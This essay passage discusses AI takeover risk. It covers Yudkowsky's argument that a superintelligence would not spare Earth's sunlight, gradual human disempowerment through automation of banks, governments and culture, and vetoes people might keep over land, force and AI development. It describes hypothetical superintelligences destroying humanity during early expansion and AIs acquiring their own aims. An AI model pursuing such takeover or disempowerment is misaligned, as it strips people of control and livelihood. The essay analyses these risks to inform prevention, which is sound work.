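Some optimists argue that a superintelligence would leave us alone because space is so large. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for us and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares this to expecting the French billionaire Bernard Arnault to send you $77 because he has $170 billion. He could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to send it. Nor would he buy a biscuit from you for $77, because he can get one for less elsewhere.

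This refutes the argument from size, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would take all the light. *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* objects that Yudkowsky should have answered a better argument, made by Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, that a superintelligence might care about people a little. If sparing us took only a two-billionth of its resources, a little care could be enough, so the size of the solar system would matter after all.

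Sparing us would be a small sacrifice only later on, though. A new superintelligence would probably have all its factories, mines and power stations on Earth, and leaving the planet's land and atmosphere alone might mean giving up much of its early growth. An AI that cared about us only slightly might spare us once it had spread across the solar system, but it might destroy us before then.

This kind of harm can happen without a superintelligence and without anyone intending it. Smith mentions that growing crops for sale probably worsened a late 19th-century famine in India that killed millions. The distant customers didn't want to starve anyone, but they could pay more for what the land produced than hungry people nearby could.

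### Losing power when nobody takes it

People might lose their influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to run. AI could gradually remove that need by replacing people in one job after another.

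Suppose a bank lets an AI approve loans without a person checking them. This saves money and gives customers answers in seconds, so other banks copy it or lose business. Later, AI also chooses the banks' investments and then their managers, so people no longer run the banks, even though nobody ever decided that they should stop.

Governments might change in a similar way. They need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives citizens some hold over them. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to seize the Russian parliament building, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed within days. Obedient machines would have stormed it. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that governments funded by oil tend to listen to their citizens less because they don't need their taxes. Norway is a hopeful exception, since it was a democracy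 before it found oil and has remained one, but it still needs its citizens for almost everything besides revenue.

Cultures have depended on people too. A belief that ruins its followers usually stops spreading when they die out or give up. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids its members to have sex, had several thousand members in the 19th century and now have only a handful. AI systems could keep spreading a harmful idea among themselves no matter how few people still believed it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes much of the paper but calls this a great point.

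Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could turn into the second. Suppose that people direct 99% of all spending and AI systems 1%, and that people's spending grows by 5% a year and AI systems' by 30%:

| Years from now | People's spending compared with today | People's share of all spending |
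|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 99% |
| 10 | 1.6 times | 92% |
| 20 | 2.7 times | 58% |
| 30 | 4.3 times | 14% |
| 40 | 7.0 times | 2% |

For decades people would mainly notice that they were getting richer. But nobody can make much more land, so people could eventually have wonderful films and medicines but nowhere to grow food. If people and AI systems spent the same fraction of their budgets on land, people could afford 99% of it at the start and 2% after 40 years, despite being seven times as rich.

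Fixing one part of this problem can make another part worse. If a government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, people who once paid for the government would depend on it for their living, and would have less to bargain with if it treated them badly. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### Wouldn't the owners object?

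People would still own the banks and the robots. If ordinary people lost their influence to shareholders, power would become dangerously concentrated, but humans would still hold it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to explain how the owners would lose power too.

They answer that legal ownership can become a formality. David Duvenaud, one of the authors, gives the example of English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once had absolute power, and many of their successors are now figureheads.

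These examples show that owners can lose power slowly without giving up their titles. But aristocrats and kings lost it to other people, such as merchants and members of parliament, who wanted it and organised to get it. For owners to lose power to AI in a similar way, the AI would need aims of its own, or competition would have to be so fierce that any owner who overruled her AI went out of business. The first possibility is close to a slow version of an ordinary AI takeover. The second differs more from a takeover, but it is hard to see why owners who were all becoming poorer or less safe would never agree on a rule to stop it.

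Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios in general include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance, the feedback that would slow them down. People can also react before any damage is done. The expectation of superintelligence could set off major conflicts before anyone builds one, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run on it. There are already signs of resistance. Smith mentions that the American senator Bernie Sanders wants a hard cap on data centres.

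This is a good reason to doubt that people would drift quietly into powerlessness, but a weaker reason to expect them to win. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice what is happening, a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't, and companies will spend some of their profits from AI on influencing politicians and the public. A strike works only while the employer needs workers, so people who object only after AI has taken over their jobs will have lost one of their best ways to resist.

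*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they appear, since a slow decline gives more warning than a sudden coup. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an AI that shared our aims might govern better and get us more of what we want.

That might well be true, but people could be well cared for and still have little say. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines humans devoted to serving ants. If they do only what ants can understand, they build bridges and spear anteaters, but they can't use a fungicide when a fungus starts killing the colonies. If they may do whatever they think ants would want, a council of humans ends up debating whether ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. A benevolent superintelligence might likewise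 help us most in ways we could neither request nor judge. We already trust surgeons whose work we don't understand, but we can ask for another surgeon, and we might not be able to replace a superintelligence.

### What would people have to keep?

Most people today owe much of their power to being useful, and they also depend on the goodwill of whoever is stronger. People may not stay useful, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee an AI's goodwill. They would be more secure if they could also veto important decisions, and if those vetoes worked no matter what any AI did.

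To prevent incapacitation, people would need a veto over the use of enough land, water and energy to live on. This is a fairly modest demand. Cropland covers about an eighth of the world's land, and according to Yudkowsky the bodies of all eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Giving each person a plot to sell or keep might not be enough. In 1887 the American government began dividing tribal land into plots that individual Native Americans could eventually sell. It sold much of the remaining land to settlers, and many owners later sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about two-thirds of the land they had held in 1887. A ban on selling the last of the farmland would protect people better, though they would have to turn down some very good offers.

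To prevent domination, people would need to be able to refuse orders without losing their livelihoods, and no AI could have a monopoly on force. Preventing disenfranchisement would take more than a veto, which only lets people block decisions. People would need a real part in choosing which AIs to build next, who commands the armed forces and what happens beyond the Earth. To help with this, Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and can keep up with other AIs.

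Vetoes can also do harm. In the 17th and 18th centuries, any single member of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament could block its laws and end the session. Neighbouring countries bribed members to use this veto, which helped to keep the state too weak to defend itself, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided it among themselves. A veto protects people only if they can live with the stalemate that follows. A veto over starting a risky new AI meets this condition fairly well, because the world carries on without that AI, but a veto over every repair to the power grid would not.

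Any such limit would also cost money, and the more it cost, the harder companies and governments would try to get round it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and to work only if countries adopt them together. People are most likely to get lasting protections while others still need their cooperation. For example, ports on the American east coast couldn't run without their dockworkers, who went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won limits on automation in a new contract the following January.
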